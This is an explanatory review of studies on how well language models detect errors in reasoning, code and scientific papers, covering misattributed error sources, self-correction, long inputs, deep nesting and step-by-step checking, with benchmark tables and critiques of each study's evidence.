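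Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, give an example of reasoning about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 states a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4, about genes and the immune system, are plausible on their own. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is obviously wrong because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. A checker that tested each step against the ones before it blamed step 5 instead of step 2.

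To find the source of an inconsistency, Wang and colleagues' method also tests whether each step supports the next. If a step seems justified but doesn't support what follows, the method examines that part more closely. It then repairs several suspect steps, one at a time, and tests whether each repair removes the inconsistency.

With four different models, the forward checker identified the first faulty step in 68–80% of flawed solutions to primary-school word problems, but in only 12–34% of flawed medical explanations. The new method identified it in 68–81% and 27–42%, respectively. With every model, it also accepted fewer of the sound medical explanations, by 2–11 percentage points, so some of the improvement came from rejecting more explanations overall.

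These scores measure only whether the checker named the exact step. A failure could mean that it blamed a later symptom, picked an unrelated step or found no error. Wang and colleagues show that checkers can confuse an error's source with its symptom, but not how often this happens.

Blaming the wrong step could also make a correction worse. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three models try to fix their own wrong solutions to word problems, with and without a hint naming the step the model thought was faulty. The hint lowered GPT-3.5's success rate from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 of its 30 errors with a hint and 5 without, although Li's abstract describes the hints as harmful to all three models. Li didn't test hints that named the true location, so the harm may come from incorrect hints or from drawing attention to a single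 step.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer errors, but that those errors are "deeper" and harder to correct. Deep errors are misreadings of the problem or faults in the logic and may require a new approach, while shallow errors are arithmetic slips that a model can fix by redoing the calculation.

The evidence comes from 500 of the more complex GSM8K word problems. Each model solved them all, then tried to correct its wrong solutions without a hint:

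| Model | Problems solved | Errors corrected | Errors classed as misreading or faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 38% |

The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30. Its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both other models' results. A few faulty answer keys among the 500 problems could also have lowered its measured rate by creating apparent errors that no model could correct.

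The error types don't fit the hypothesis well either. Most of Haiku's errors were deep by Li's definition, yet Haiku corrected a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5, whose errors were mostly arithmetic. The models classified their own errors and no human checked the results, so a model that misunderstood a problem may not have labelled the misunderstanding as its error.

A simpler explanation is that the problems a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard, so a second attempt is also likely to fail. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of error depth, researchers could plant arithmetic slips and misreadings in solutions to the same problems, then compare how often each model fixes each kind of error.

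A narrower version of the idea has better support. Zhou and colleagues' results make it likely that strong models' errors are harder to detect. Evidence from three outdated models can't establish whether those errors are also harder to correct once a checker has found them.

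## How does the length of the input affect error detection?

Checkers tend to do worse on longer inputs, partly because length itself can weaken a model's reasoning, even when the model can quote every relevant word. But shortening the input can remove information the checker needs to recognise an error. Most of the direct evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller now.

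### Three effects of length

Suppose the interval function, with `<` where the request needs `<=`, is one of 300 functions in a booking program. The rule that touching intervals count as overlapping is a single sentence in a long specification. A checker reads everything and approves the program. Length could have contributed in three ways:

- The checker never connected the function with the sentence, so it had nothing to compare the code with. This is a failure of retrieval.
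- It found both and could have quoted them word for word, but it reasoned about them less well than if they had been alone on a page.
- It judged each function as well as ever, but it had 300 of them to judge and so more chances to miss something.

More functions also mean more false alarms, because even a low false-alarm rate per function adds up over hundreds of them.

A single score usually mixes these effects, and it can rise or fall with the number of functions even when the model's ability to judge one function stays the same. A checker has to find only one error to correctly reject a whole program, so a long program with many errors may be easier to judge than a short program with one. If the checker has to name the faulty line, a long program is harder because it has more lines to choose from.

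A search tool may help with retrieval, and a shorter input may help with reasoning, but neither reduces the number of functions that somebody has to check.

### Worse reasoning with perfect retrieval

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of input length on reasoning. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words.) The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and a simple exercise that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

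In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question exactly. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy at answering them still fell by 24.2%.

To test whether the essays had distracted the model, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and performance still fell. In one example problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it correctly calculates that x2 is 100, but three lines later writes that it doesn't have the value of x2 and can't solve the problem.

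Finally, the team blocked the model from attending to the filler, so the text it could use differed from the short version only in the distance between words. The table shows accuracy with no gap and with a gap of 30,000 blocked tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no gap | Llama-3.1-8B, long gap | Mistral-7B, no gap | Mistral-7B, long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
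| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Du and colleagues connect these results with earlier work that attributes such losses to training, which gives models much more practice with some positions in a text than with others. But the distance between the evidence and the question can't be the only cause, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the spaces came first and the evidence was right next to the question.

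Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every variable sum. GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics and 3 on programming, while Gemini gained 6 on mathematics and lost 2 on programming. But a Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite a long input, so retrieval was shown to be intact only for the two small open models.

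Models recovered much of the lost accuracy when they first copied out the relevant evidence, then solved the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the copy. This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long collections of documents.

Copying out the claim and the source passages that bear on it should help a checker that has a particular claim to verify. This is less useful when the checker is looking for an unknown error, because it can't yet identify which passages to copy.

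### Remembering code and remembering what it does

A model can often reproduce a function from a long file even when it can't work out what the function does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call reproducing the code lexical recall and understanding what it does semantic recall. A checker needs semantic recall because semantic errors are errors in what the code does.

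To measure semantic recall, the team generated functions on the same pattern as this one:

```python
def shift(n):
    out = [0, 0, 0, 0]
    out[2] = n + 36
    out[0] = n - 57
    out[3] = n - 12
    out[1] = n + 91
    return out
```

For an input of 70, the correct answer is `[13, 161, 106, 58]`. The numbers are random, so the model can't guess the result from similar code it saw in training. No line depends on another, so a wrong entry points to a problem with one line.

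Štorek and colleagues placed each function at different points among 20 to 80 unrelated Python functions (about 16,000 tokens at most). Most of the ten models could copy out the whole function wherever it stood, but working out its result was harder. For three of the larger models, DeepSeek Coder V2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, accuracy on the second task fell by up to 54 percentage points on average as the context grew and the function moved towards the middle or later half. Two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, got almost no results right even with 20 other functions.

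Some of the wrong answers were unfinished. When the function was near the middle of the input, Llama 3.3 70B and several other models more often left an entry as an expression, such as `81 - 43` instead of 38. They had found the right line and the right number but hadn't done the subtraction.

GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect at these sums, perhaps because it had memorised additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy again depended on position and fell by up to 31 points. GPT-4.1 accepts up to a million tokens, so a model's advertised input limit is weak evidence of how well it reasons over much shorter inputs.

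Lexical recall was a poor predictor of semantic recall. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B were good at copying single lines from a long context but much worse at working out results, while Llama 3.3 70B showed nearly the opposite pattern. Developers often advertise long-context models with tests in which the model must find a sentence hidden in a long text. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that the model can check a long program.

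Models also guess at parts of the input they miss. Štorek and colleagues deleted half the lines from ordinary short functions and asked models for the output. Accuracy fell by about 60%, but the models still answered many questions correctly, apparently by guessing from what such code normally does. Such guessing could be harmful in a checker, because faulty code often looks like the correct version, and a guess based on that resemblance will describe what the programmer intended. For example, a checker that retains only that the interval function is an overlap test will miss the error in it.

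None of the ten models reasons at length before answering. One that works through the lines in writing might lose less.

### Long chains of reasoning

The experiments described so far measure skills that checking depends on, while *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests error detection directly. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 solutions that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions average about 4,400 tokens and 16 sections, and human annotators marked the sections that contain errors.

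The team compared two kinds of checker. Critics are general models that read the whole solution and list every faulty section. Process reward models, or step scorers, score the solution section by section, and He and colleagues counted unusually low scores as rejections.

The critics did much worse on solutions of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000–3,000. The step scorers' performance varied less with length, which He and colleagues attribute to the scorers judging one section at a time. But the step scorers were less accurate overall. The best of them had an F1 score of 29%, compared with 41% for the best critic, GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo found 57% of the faulty sections, but only about 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty.

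Length may not be the only reason the critics declined. Reasoning models tend to write more when a problem is hard, so the errors in longer solutions may be harder to find. If difficulty fully explained the decline, the step scorers should have declined on the same solutions too, but several of them scored so low that their accuracy could not have fallen much further.

Step scorers could still help narrow the search for errors in a long solution. The best one gave its lowest score to a faulty section in 49% of solutions, so a critic or a person could start reading at the lowest-scored section.

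Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors, such as choosing an approach that can't solve the problem. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A checker can often test a calculation by reading a line or two, but to judge a strategy it has to consider the goal and the rest of the argument. Longer inputs therefore probably make strategy errors harder to detect to a greater extent than calculation errors, although DeltaBench's overall figures for error types can't confirm this.

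### Longer programs

An early test of error-finding in long code was *Bug in the Code Stack*, by Lee, Sharma and Hu (2024), in *Bug in the Code Stack*. They joined short Python samples into files of 500 to 16,000 tokens, planted one syntax error in each and asked for its line and type. Accuracy depended heavily on the model:

| Model | 500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
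| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 72% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 50% | 18% |

Each model had only 25 trials at each length, so GPT-4o's decline could be due to chance, but Claude 3 Opus's decline is far too large for that. Many models also did worse when the error was near the middle of the file.

*RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used code from real projects in eight programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model overall, named the type of error correctly in 51% of files under 500 tokens and 43% of files with 500–1,000 tokens. It found at least one faulty line in 21% of the shorter files and 13% of the longer ones. Some of the drop in finding faulty lines would happen even with no loss of ability, because a longer file has more lines to choose from. This doesn't explain the drop in naming the error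 type, because the list of possible types stays the same.

Both studies provide little evidence about semantic errors. Every error in the first is a syntax error, as are more than half of those in RepoDebug. Liu and colleagues ran all their faulty programs and found that only about 5% compiled without failing at once. A compiler or a quick run would expose nearly all the others. These results show that models can miss even obvious faults in longer code, but they don't measure how often models catch errors in code that runs and does the wrong thing.

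### Whole scientific papers

Scientific papers are a better test, because their errors are real and often subtle. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 recent papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The papers average about 13,000 tokens and 18 images. Each model read a complete paper and listed the errors it found and their locations.

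OpenAI's o3 caught 21% of the errors, the most of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 10%, and the other eight models caught 6% or less. Only 6% of o3's objections matched a known error, which implies that it raised about four objections per paper. Some of the models' unmatched objections might have been correct, but when experts checked the objections to a few of the papers, they found only one that was, which pointed out a wrong unit.

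To find out how much length contributed, Son and colleagues repeated the test with only the page that contained the error. The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points.

| Checker | Change in catch rate | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 | +4.7 |
| o3 | +8.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 | −0.4 |

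The gains for Gemini and o3 are substantial, but users could not get them in practice just by shortening the input. The researchers chose each page because it contained an error, which removed most of the search. A real user would have to submit every page, and the model would also raise false alarms on pages without errors. Precision should also improve on a single page because there is less correct material to flag by mistake.

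The choice of errors also favoured short inputs, since the 36 cases in the one-page test were those in which a single page was most likely to be enough. The test left out errors that span several sections. It also left out all errors in equations and proofs, the largest group in SPOT, because a mathematical argument often relies on notation and results from earlier pages.

Even with one page, o3 probably missed most of the errors. It had caught only about a fifth of them in full papers, and the one-page test excluded the proof errors o3 was best at finding. Length was hardly the problem for the weaker models, which failed almost as often with one page as with the whole paper.

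### Is a shorter input better?

Some errors can be detected only with the surrounding context, so the one-page result doesn't mean a checker should get as little text as possible. The interval function, for example, is wrong only because it doesn't match the request, so a checker that doesn't see the request can't detect the error.

Distance between related passages can mislead a checker. For example, o3 wrongly reported a contradiction in a chemistry paper that gives the best acid concentration as 0.006–0.016 M (moles per litre) but uses 0.2 M in its recipes. The lower figure is for the final mixture and the higher one is for the acid before mixing, but the paper never spells out the conversion. A checker that saw only one of the figures would have avoided this false alarm, but it would also have missed a real contradiction between them.

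Son and colleagues also removed all the figures from papers whose errors were detectable from the text alone. Weaker models improved slightly, with GPT-4.1's catch rate rising from 0.5% to 8.4%. The two strongest models got worse, with o3 falling from 34.6% to 25.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.7% to 6.9%. Results varied a lot between runs, but the pattern makes sense if strong models use the figures to understand the paper while the figures distract weak models.

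#### More context for code review

Adding relevant material doesn't always help, even when the total stays short. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, had eight models review 100 real pull requests and compared their comments with those of the human reviewers. Each model saw three versions of every pull request:

- the changed lines with a short summary, at about 2,000 tokens
- the same with surrounding code and notes on how it behaves, at about 2,200 tokens
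- all of this with an outline of the tests, at about 2,500 tokens.

With the first version, the models found 21–31% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. Kumar compared the versions using a combined score that rewards catching those problems and penalises invented or repetitive comments. All eight models scored lower with the third version than with the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122, and most of that drop came when the surrounding code was added.

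The extra code did the most harm on problems that a reviewer can understand only by looking at the surrounding code, where it should have helped most. Sonnet's score on these problems fell from 0.22 to 0.10 between the first and second versions. Its score stayed about the same on problems visible in the changed lines themselves.

As Kumar points out, length can't explain this, because the versions differ by only 500 tokens. Kumar's explanation is that models struggle to focus on the changed lines when unchanged code appears alongside them. Two other explanations are possible:

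- A model with more code to read may comment on parts that the human reviewers ignored. That would lower its combined score even if it still caught the same problems. The leaderboard gives catch rates only for the first version, so it isn't clear that the models caught fewer problems with more context.
- The added material may have displaced some of the changes. Kumar's target for the mix of material is 40% changed code, which would be about 1,000 tokens in the fullest version, and the system drops any file that doesn't fit. Some models may therefore have seen less of the code they were supposed to review.

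The result is still a good reason not to add context indiscriminately. It is weaker evidence for Kumar's advice to give reviewers only the changed lines. A model that sees only those lines can't notice that a change breaks something elsewhere.

### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

Newer models find far more errors in full papers. In June 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of 29 equation and proof errors (55%) from SPOT in a single reading of each paper.

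The paper exaggerates the progress by comparing this with the best original SPOT result of 21%. That figure covers all 91 errors, including duplicated images, and o3 found none of the duplicated images even in four attempts. It found 63% of equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts. Google's grading was also more lenient, because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while Son and colleagues also required the right location.

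Google's tool, which uses the same Gemini model, found 26 of the 29 errors (90%). It first divides a paper into segments by theme and gives the difficult ones more computing time. Separate reviewers then examine the segments, with the whole paper available for context. In one paper, the model accepted a false claim about linear maps in a single reading, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

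Dividing the paper also addresses another problem with long inputs. Checking a difficult proof takes a lot of written reasoning, and a model that has to check a whole paper in one pass may run out of space for that reasoning or skim the hard parts. However, the tool uses much more computation than a single pass, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from dividing the paper.

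False alarms remain a concern. When Google offered earlier versions of the tool to authors at two computer science conferences, only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

On easy tasks, input length mattered much less for the best models of 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o lost little accuracy at finding syntax errors in longer files, and GPT-4.1 lost almost none on two-digit sums. But GPT-4.1 did lose accuracy with length when the sums were harder, and finding a semantic error is usually harder than adding four-digit numbers. Length may therefore still reduce accuracy, but on harder problems and longer inputs than before.

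None of these studies measures how input length affects the share of the same errors that a 2026 model catches, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. A controlled test would place the same faulty functions in programs of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 tokens, always with the specification included. It would also need correct versions of those functions, to show whether a checker catches more errors only because it rejects more code.

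## How does deep nesting affect error detection?

Models get much worse at working out what code does as its nesting deepens, especially when they must answer without writing out the steps. Deep nesting therefore probably makes errors harder to find, even in a short text, but few studies have tested this directly.

### What counts as nesting

Conditions, loops, calls, brackets and other structures are nested when one contains another. The nesting depth is the largest number of structures open at once.

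For example, a shop gives members a full refund within 30 days and half after that, and gives non-members nothing. A model writes this:

```python
def refund(member, days):
    if member:
        if days <= 30:
            return "full"
    else:
        return "half"
    return "none"
```

The `else` is one level too far to the left, so it belongs to the membership test instead of the test of days. A member who returns an item on day 31 gets nothing, and a non-member gets half. Indenting two lines by four more spaces fixes both mistakes.

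To see the error, a checker that reaches the `else` has to know which conditions are still open and which one the `else` belongs to. Each extra level adds another condition to track, and confusing two of them changes the meaning of everything inside. The function has only seven lines, so length is hardly the problem. A flat list of 50 refund rules would be much longer, but a checker could judge each rule separately.

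### A chain of nested calls

Nested function calls show the difficulty in its simplest form:

```python
def ship(x): return pack(x) + 3
def pack(x): return wrap(x) + 1
def wrap(x): return x + 2
```

To work out `ship(10)`, you have to follow the calls through `pack` to `wrap`, which gives 12, then work back out, adding 1 and then 3 to get 16. The sums are easy, but you can't do the outer ones until you've done the inner ones. Writing down that `wrap(10)` is 12 helps because you can then forget about `wrap` and work on a shorter chain.

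A model that answers immediately can't make such notes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, measured how deep a chain models can follow without them. They gave 11 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a list of one-line functions like these and asked for the value of a chain of up to 24 of them. When the chain was short, they filled out the list with comment lines to keep the prompt the same length at every depth. The models could write at most eight tokens.

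With one function, the models were right 88–100% of the time. The best result fell to 52% with four functions and 15% with eight. Telling the models the order of the calls changed their average accuracy by at most 9 percentage points, so the main difficulty was probably carrying the result from one call to the next rather than working out the order.

The team then split each chain into separate prompts, starting with the innermost function. For instance, they asked for `wrap(10)` in the first prompt, then gave its value in the next and asked for `pack(10)`. For chains of eight functions, this raised the accuracy of the eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models from 1–15% to 43–99%. Mistral-Small-24B still got 70% of the 24-function chains right.

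Splitting the chain into larger pieces worked less well. Four of the models could resolve two or three levels in one prompt at least 80% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues also gave them pieces of that size. A chain of eight levels then took three or four prompts, but accuracy was 24–51%, compared with 43–99% for the same models with one level per prompt.

#### How errors compound

Each prompt uses the previous answer, so one mistake normally makes the final result wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a chain of $d$ steps right with probability

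$$P(\text{chain correct}) = p^d.$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step gets 92% of eight-step chains right, because $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$. At 90% per step, it gets only 43% right. This explains why larger pieces did worse despite needing fewer prompts. Four two-level pieces at 80% each give about 41%. A two-level piece would have to be right 98% of the time to match two single steps at 99%.

Splitting the nested task into separate prompts hardly helped the three OLMo-2 models, which reached only 4–6% accuracy with eight functions. With two functions, it lowered their accuracy from 43–72% to 37–59%. The models were good at evaluating a single function, so they probably had trouble with the later prompts, where a number replaces one of the functions. Splitting a nested task helps only if the model can reliably handle the pieces.

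### Is depth a fixed limit?

Zhang and colleagues trained small models with 2 to 12 layers on nested plans that were all 194 tokens long. The depth a model could handle depended on the depth of the plans in its training data, and the number of layers made no consistent difference. Nearly all the models trained on plans up to two levels deep managed only two levels, and those trained on plans up to eight levels deep managed 9–12. This result doesn't support an assumption behind part of their theory, that each level of nesting uses up some of a model's layers, which would mean that a deep enough structure exceeds the fixed number it has.

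This fits *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which notes that the attention mechanism can in principle handle nesting up to a fixed depth. Whether a particular model does so would then depend on what it learned. The models tested here were small, so the results may not carry over to large ones. Current models may have learned to follow deeper structures.

Other experiments suggest that depth causes difficulty independently of length. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small models on artificial languages and found that the models could handle longer openings to a text but not very deeply nested ones. In a tiny test, GPT-5.1 Instant solved all five long, flat arithmetic expressions but only two of five nested seven levels deep.

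*Certify What You Plant* (2026) reports a similar pattern in logic problems. On problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy was 58% when the proof needed up to seven steps and 17% when it needed 13 or more. Depth here means a chain of dependent steps, which isn't quite the same as nesting. In every error the researchers traced by hand, the model reported a premise as missing when it was in the text. A checker that made this mistake would reject a sound argument.

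### Predicting what nested code does

Studies of ordinary code also find that models struggle with nesting, although its effect is harder to isolate there. Liu and Jabbarvand (2025), in *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning*, tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on predicting the output of 1,450 Python programs. The models struggled most with nested conditions and nested loops. Accuracy also fell as loops ran for more iterations, so a program can be hard to trace even if its code is short and has little nesting.

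Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, found the same weakness with newer models and more realistic code. They tested five models, each in a stronger and a weaker reasoning setting or version, on 500 problems. The models had to predict a function's output from its input and, in a second task, find an input that would produce a given output. The second task resembles a checker's search for a case that exposes an error. The models did worst on nested conditions and loops in both tasks.

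The average success rate at predicting outputs was 72% on the simpler problems and 36% on the more complex ones. For predicting inputs, it was 66% and 28%. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, fell from 78% to 44% on outputs and from 72% to 34% on inputs.

Nesting is only one of nine measures the team used to sort the problems, so the whole drop can't be attributed to it. The complex problems also call more outside libraries and use more complicated data. For input prediction, the correlation between nesting and success ranged from −0.23 to −0.57, depending on the model. The number of possible paths through the code had a similar correlation with success, from −0.19 to −0.63.

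The stronger reasoning settings improved success by only about 5 percentage points. The prompts told every model to work step by step, so this small gain doesn't contradict the benefit of writing out intermediate results. But written steps can contain mistakes. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out how many times a loop would run but gave one of the loop's variables the wrong value in the first round. The mistake carried through the later steps, and the model predicted an error message that the program doesn't produce.

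#### How much does one more level matter?

In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) tried to estimate the effect of nesting separately. They asked two older models to predict the outputs of 300 Python functions without showing any reasoning. They grouped the functions mainly by nesting depth and the number of independent paths through the code.

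| Complexity of function | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Medium | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| High | 52.8% | 47.2% |

The team then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others, including the amount of code, constant. Each extra level of nesting multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.71 for DeepSeek and 0.73 for CodeLlama. If DeepSeek would get a function right 80% of the time, one more level would lower this to about 74%. That estimate is rough because deeply nested functions usually also have more branches. All the high-complexity functions also came from two collections of harder problems, which may be difficult for reasons these measures don't capture.

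In a smaller test, the models gave one- or two-sentence answers to questions about 60 of the functions. DeepSeek correctly answered 95% of the questions about a function's purpose but only 80% of those about edge cases. CodeLlama scored 85% and 65%. The gaps are uncertain because there were only 20 questions of each kind. They are still worrying for code review, because a checker can understand a function's purpose and miss an error in an edge case, such as when two intervals touch.

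#### Invented languages

Models may handle ordinary code partly by recognising familiar patterns. Li, Chen and Yu (2026) made this harder in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* by inventing small programming languages for controlling a robot and replacing the keywords with meaningless strings. They gave the model the grammar and instructions in English, and it had to write the program.

With nesting limited to two levels, 42% of the programs Mimo-V2-flash wrote were valid and 39% had exactly the right structure. With a limit of 20 levels, those shares fell to 10% and 0.5%. Deeper programs also tend to be longer, so depth may not account for the whole decline. Branching also made the task harder. With the limit held at ten levels, removing every `else` raised the share of programs with the right structure from 9% to 15%.

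Written reasoning helped a lot with shallow programs. Without it, Mimo wrote a valid program only 9.5% of the time at depth two. Even with written reasoning, the rate still collapsed to 0.5% at depth 20. In one common failure, a model lost track of its position in a nested sequence and repeated a whole block.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) also suggests that models lose track of structure as depth increases. In its tests, models had to reconstruct a nested expression from a written version of it. Missing or extra operators made up 46% of the errors at depth two and 74% at depth six.

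The problem also occurs outside code. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) paired nested loops with word problems that require the same repeated calculations. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B did worse on the word problems than on the loops.

### Does nesting hide errors from a checker?

All of this evidence concerns following or writing nested structures, which is a different task from finding errors in them. Finding an error can be easier if it is visible in a single line. For example, if the request says that `pack` should add 1 and the code adds 2, a reviewer can see the mistake however long the chain of calls is. It can also be harder, because a prediction test gives the model a specific case to trace, while a reviewer has to come up with one.

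#### Nested brackets

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known direct test, BIG-Bench Mistake, which is built from solutions to five kinds of puzzle. In one kind of puzzle, the solver gets a sequence such as `( [ { }` and must close the remaining brackets in the right order. It goes through the characters one at a time and notes which brackets are still open. After `}`, these are `(` and `[`, so the answer is `] )`.

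The checker reads a solution by Google's PaLM 2 and identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. GPT-4 was right on 17% of the bracket solutions when it read each one as a whole and 44% when it judged each step separately. However, checking step by step also made the models more likely to report errors in correct solutions.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with newer models. The table gives the share of solutions judged correctly on four of the five puzzles.

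| Checker | Brackets | Arithmetic | Tracking swapped objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, without long reasoning | 15.2% | 76.0% | 82.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with long reasoning | 38.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 50.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 73.5% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 50.7% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% |

Models have improved a lot at this since GPT-4. The o3 model did nearly as well on the bracket puzzle as on arithmetic, so poor results on it are not inevitable. Results from the two Qwen3 versions suggest that reasoning at length is especially useful for brackets, since it more than doubled the score there and left the arithmetic and object tracking scores almost unchanged. A checker with room to write can keep its own list of open brackets and compare it with the solution. An optimised prompt for this puzzle in *Streamlined Reflective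 Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) has the checker do this one character at a time.

These scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from depth. The bracket solutions averaged 24.5 steps, more than twice the average for any other puzzle, so their length may also have made them harder to check.

#### Invented grammars and real code

Li and colleagues also tested detection in their invented languages, by asking ten models whether programs with up to ten levels of nesting were valid. About half of the programs had a fault, such as a mismatched delimiter. Qwen3-235B judged 92% of the programs correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 86%, GPT-5.2 75%, and MiniMax M2.1, the worst, 41%. These faults are syntax errors, which a parser would find at once. The test also used a single depth limit, so the results don't show whether detection gets worse as nesting increases.

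The direct evidence from real code is mostly researchers' observations. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, models that reviewed warnings about possible bugs often overlooked boundary conditions in code with many loops or deeply nested conditions. But the functions that every method got wrong were also about 96 lines longer than average, so length may have been part of the problem. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) also finds that models often fail to work out the order in which code runs when its control structures are complex. This can lead a checker to miss errors, or to raise false alarms about dangerous paths that the program can never take.

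#### Nested proofs

A proof is nested when it makes one assumption inside another. For example, it might assume that a number is even and then, while the first assumption still holds, assume that the number is also greater than 10. Each assumption holds only until its own part of the proof ends. Using it after that is an error, even if the step looks reasonable by itself.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on 50 formal proofs with an average nesting depth of 5.3. Nine of the proofs each contained one planted error. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the right verdict 69% of the time, whereas a checker that approved every proof would have scored 82%.

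Opus scored only 69%, so it must have rejected at least 16% of the sound proofs, even if it missed all nine errors. If it caught all nine, it must have rejected about 38%. Deeply nested proofs may therefore cause many false alarms as well as missed errors, although one set of proofs isn't enough to separate the effect of depth from other sources of difficulty.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject when shown them separately. Nesting may be part of the reason, but the difference between writing a proof and judging a single step could also explain this.

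## Does checking piece by piece lower the error rate?

Checking piece by piece can lower the error rate of the work a checker accepts if the checker judges a piece better than the whole. There is some reason to expect that it does, since models often reject a faulty inference when they see it alone, and most could follow a long chain of nested calls only when they took it one call at a time. In several experiments, most of the benefit came from a drop in false alarms, even though each extra piece is another chance to raise one.

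### Ways to divide a check

If a solution is already divided into steps, the checker can label each one right or wrong. Pandit and colleagues did this in Hard2Verify, rejecting a solution if any step was labeled wrong.

A checklist divides the request instead of the output. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each request into a list of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. If someone asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a good list includes questions on whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris and whether the response avoids the word. The checker then receives the request, the response and one question at a time.

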